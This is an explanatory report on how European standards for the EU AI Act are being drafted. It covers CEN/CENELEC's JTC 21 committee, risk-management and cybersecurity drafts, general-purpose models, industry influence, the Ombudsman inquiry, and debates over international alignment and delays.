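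The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was out for enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026. CEN describes its measures as "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which is hardly more precise than the Act. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the draft contains at least one concrete example: an AI assistant for email needs access to read messages, but not the ability to send or delete them. An inspector could check these permissions in minutes without a numerical threshold. Rules like this are easier to write because permissions are part of the ordinary software around the model, which engineers can examine piece by piece.

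*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes a related criticism of the NIST framework, which concerns an organisation's process and not "the model's measured behavior". The taxonomy is a vocabulary for AI audits, so it naturally favours testing, but the criticism also applies to prEN 18228. If the Commission cites that standard in its present form, a company that follows it will have the presumption of conformity while using a limit it chose itself.

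### General-purpose models

Conventional risk standards start from a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose model has a very broad intended use or none. The same model could be used to advise patients or interview job applicants, and each use would have different requirements. Developers therefore concentrate on generic risks, such as hate speech or the disclosure of personal data. Pouget and Zuhdi expected this to leave much of the work to the companies that build products on these models.

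Those companies often lack the access they would need. Safety standards are usually written for a developer who controls the data, the design and the testing. A company that builds recruitment software on someone else's language model did not choose the training data and may know little about it. It can train the model further on its own examples, but it is uncertain how much this reduces bias.

The Act's reference to the "state of the art" does not help much either. The Commission says the phrase means established and proven techniques, not the latest research. But the safety policies that leading companies published for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 showed no consensus on the right approach. Pouget and Zuhdi asked whether any technique was both established and adequate.

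Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that standards state how existing safety rules apply to these models and how much access to the model they assume. They also wanted standards to set out what model developers must disclose and how companies using a model should evaluate it. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, is a precedent. It requires manufacturers to assess the safety of any off-the-shelf software they use, and to add controls and tests if the supplier's documentation is inadequate. Pouget and Zuhdi also wanted CEN and CENELEC to work with two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance. They suggested technical reports as a faster option, because standards take about three years to develop.

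The Commission had requested no standards for these models by October 2026, but the Act and a voluntary code of practice now provide part of what the paper recommended. The Act requires model developers to supply technical documentation, and a company that builds a high-risk system on a model must account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. The code, published on 10 July 2025, covers copyright, training data, safety testing and the evaluation of systemic risks, which are the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

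Some of the code's requirements are purely about process. Under Commitment 8, developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". These duties still needed explaining more than a year after the code appeared. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how to interpret this one commitment and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. An inspector can use a checklist to see whether a company has assigned all four, but verifying that its risk culture is healthy is about as hard as verifying that a recruiter's oversight is effective.

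## What did European analysts add, and where do they disagree?

European think tanks and campaign groups mostly agreed with Pouget that the standards would arrive late and leave hard questions open, but disagreed about why. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a standards committee had no authority to answer those questions, while Corporate Europe Observatory blamed the influence of large companies. The Center for Data Innovation complained that the EU had shut out many of the world's experts.

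### Who may decide?

*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, starts from the EU's rule that lawmakers make the political choices and standards organisations handle the technical ones. The EU law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so a standard only has to cover how to meet and measure them. The AI Act gives no such figure for "acceptable" risk, which leaves that choice to the standards committee or, if the committee avoids it, to each company.

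Galvagna interviewed seven people in spring 2022, five of whom took part in JTC 21. They expected the committee to avoid it. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy Ernst & Young, who led one of its working groups, said the experts "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy". He expected the standards to tell companies which steps to take and what to record, without setting thresholds. The 2026 draft on risk management matches his expectation.

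James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, used hiring software to explain the difficulty. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and the software shortlists ten people. Five women get through if the list must contain equal numbers of each sex, but two if it must mirror the pool of applicants. Davenport pointed out that no British or EU law specifies which is right, yet a programmer has to pick one. He thought it "not reasonable" for politicians to ask a standards committee to answer a question that they had not answered themselves.

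This reluctance could suit industry, since a standard without thresholds is easier to meet, and another interviewee, David Filip, worked for Huawei. But Davenport is an academic, and Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented trade unions, also said that "nobody wants standards to replace law and policy". Only five people were interviewed, before the committee had a formal request, and most of the other experts whose names were public declined. Still, the interviewees' forecast has held up for four years.

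It also explains why Galvagna doubts that wider participation alone would be enough. A human rights lawyer who joins the committee cannot settle what "acceptable" means if the other members think the question is not theirs to answer. She could still improve the standards in other ways. In an IEEE group on algorithmic bias, members without a computing background prompted annexes on cultural differences and on how different legal systems treat bias. A consumer representative might notice that a dull rule about record-keeping determines whether a rejected applicant can challenge the decision.

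Few such people have the resources to take part. Saint-Aubin estimated that work on each standard takes two to ten hours a month, and a standard generally takes two to five years to complete. The trade unions commented on one 60-page standard, and their suggestions appeared in a single footnote. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to another for six years and changed one line. Filip said that industry experts are also lucky to get one to three lines into a final text, so the footnote and the changed line are weaker evidence of exclusion than they seem.

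ANEC's experience with a standard for lift buttons is more telling. Its drafters came mainly from five dominant manufacturers, and they chose a colour contrast too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to cite the standard because it failed the accessibility requirements. Testers can check whether people with poor sight can read a button, but the law does not say what a fair shortlist is, so the Commission would find it harder to reject a standard on bias.

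Galvagna therefore makes two sets of proposals. To widen participation, the EU could fund groups working on privacy, education or fair elections. It now funds four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and none of them has a vote in CEN or CENELEC. She also proposes a hub to train newcomers and collect their views. For the political questions, she suggests common specifications written after broad consultation, or a benchmarking institute that would decide how to measure risks to rights and which levels are acceptable.

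Neither set of rules exists yet. Article 15 of the final Act only tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Common specifications also have a democratic weakness, because the national representatives who vote on them are usually unelected officials from trade and economy ministries, though these officials, unlike a committee of company experts, answer to elected governments. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a similar idea, a call for a "twin track" system in which the Commission would preside over the drafting.

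CEPS, a Brussels think tank, put more faith in participation. Its April 2023 commentary, *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap*, called for new forms of democratic accountability, for instance by involving civil society more effectively. It also called for the standards to be publicly available, criticised JTC 21 for not disclosing who its members were, and described the two-year deadline as "possibly unrealistic".

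Those demands conflict. Filip told Galvagna that a more inclusive committee takes longer to agree, although he thought the result was worth it. CEN and CENELEC chose speed in October 2025, when they let a small group finish the most delayed drafts. They consulted the four funded organisations on that decision, but it still favoured people who were already taking part.

### Who is in the room?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and checked sources such as conference profiles. They found 143 people:

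| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the committee. More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on it. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

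The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their role on LinkedIn, which is an obvious reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online, though the observatory saw none.

The committee's secretariat did not answer the observatory's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, did answer questions, and agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended transparency as a key principle of the standards organisations. It also acknowledged that industry was still the majority, and argued that such technical work needs industry's input.

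A year later the European Commission gave a different figure, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's group on inclusiveness, led by the trade union confederation, sent to members in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied or what counts as independent.

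The two counts differ less than they seem to. In the observatory's sample, 45 percent of people belonged to neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants were self-employed and described themselves as independent, the corporate majority would disappear, so neither count is enough to establish who dominates the committee.

Better evidence comes from the national standards bodies, which hold the votes. A few publish their membership. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members of the AI committee came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out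 to have the same line manager.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed on, but they could still influence the committee's decision. An officer of one national committee said about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. With so few people writing, a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting gains influence far beyond its share of the membership.

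### The ombudsman's case

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint was against the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. The ombudsman's summary identifies the complainant only as "a non-governmental organisation", but the Commission's reply names it.

The observatory's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The observatory concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents, much as the Commission does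 for its own expert groups.

Teresa Anjinho, the ombudswoman, opened an inquiry that September, put detailed questions to the European Commission and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard has legal effects only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the court's reasoning therefore does not cover drafts. It added that it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

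The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because the same rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy all of the expert groups' rules. But the observatory had mainly asked for disclosure, and company experts can disclose their employers without leaving the committee. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

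In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November and announced the result two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged it to use its available means to make them more transparent, and made several suggestions. The observatory therefore won some support for its main demand, although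 she rejected its charge. That support may come too late for the first standards, because the Commission's request expires at the end of February 2027.

Anjinho also found that standards receive a "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. The details of that review affect whether the standards can consist mainly of process requirements. The Commission no longer uses outside consultants to assess the AI standards, but it has kept their checklist. Under that checklist, tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

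On a strict reading, the draft on risk management would have difficulty passing because it lets each company choose its own limit. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission has since cited EN 18286, but that standard covers an article about company management, so the other drafts will be a better test of how strict the review is.

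### Too European, or not European enough?

Cory's *The EU's Approach to AI Standards Is Protectionist* describes almost the opposite problem. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, while the Commission's request was still a draft. He objected that the EU had bypassed ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, which had worked on AI since 2019. It had also left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which CEPS describes as generally more open to individual foreign companies. Cory argued that the EU lacks some of the expertise it needs, and that purely regional standards would cut its companies off from the world market.

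The observatory's figures cast doubt on the claim that the committee shuts out foreign companies. Nearly a quarter of the corporate experts it found worked for American firms, and one member recalled meetings where nobody else was European. A foreign company can join through a branch in a member country, and interviewees suspected that some companies hire consultants where they have no office. This is easy for Microsoft but not for a small company in Toronto. The system is therefore more likely to exclude small foreign firms and independent specialists than the multinationals that worry the observatory.

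The committee also took international work into account. The European Files points to long-standing agreements between the European and international standards organisations, under which suitable international standards take priority. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts.

The case for separate European standards is based largely on objections to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. American companies pushed to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. The European Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights.

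Suppose a recruitment software company finds that its product marks down applicants who have taken maternity leave. Fixing the fault would cost €200,000, and the company expects to lose only €50,000 in complaints and lawsuits. If it considers only the risk to itself, it can reasonably leave the fault alone. The AI Act requires it to consider the harm to the applicants, even if that harm costs the company little.

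International standards also tend to contain recommendations, but a standard needs firm requirements to support a presumption of conformity. In *Harmonizing Artificial Intelligence*, Larsen (2022) summarises a related concern from a 2021 Oxford Information Labs study, which is that nothing guarantees that international standards respect EU rights and values. The study still supported cooperation with the international bodies, so that AI standards would work across borders.

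The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. This delay is a real drawback of writing a separate European standard, and it supports Cory's warning about time. The outcome of the dispute also counts against the view that large companies simply get what they want from the committee. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and the European project, yet the experts agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required.

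Cory shared Pouget's technical doubts, saying that nobody knows how to make AI systems respect fundamental rights, or whether it is possible. Pouget wanted the EU to set a high bar even if many neural networks failed it. But Cory feared that the EU would outlaw the most innovative AI, and wanted it to revise the requirements that could not work in practice.

### Would more time help?

Cory also asked the EU to extend the standards process, and he was right that the original deadline was unworkable. Lawmakers have since given companies until December 2027 or August 2028. How much this helps depends on why the standards are late. Cory blamed haste, in which case extra months could produce better texts. Galvagna found that the committee lacks the authority to say how much discrimination is too much, and more time would not give it that authority.

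Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies welcomed delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The observatory offers no direct evidence of intent. It makes a stronger point about small companies, which look to the standards to learn what the Act requires and so remain uncertain for longer when the standards are late. Postponing the rules spares these companies from complying without that help, but only if the standards arrive well before the new dates.

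Small companies do have some influence on the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents them, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives it about €1.65 million a year for its work on standards in all fields, including AI. The Oxford Information Labs study recommended lower costs for small firms, a fast track for AI standards and other tools to help companies comply.

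That study also raised a concern about the wait between the end of drafting and citation in the Official Journal. For EN 18286 the wait was about three months, while the committee spent years on the draft, so a faster review in Brussels would save little time. Guidance from the Commission could help sooner, because it does not need the committee's agreement. It could also address Davenport's question about shortlists, which the committee's experts said was for lawmakers to decide. The Commission has said that any such alternative must be available by the time the obligations apply.
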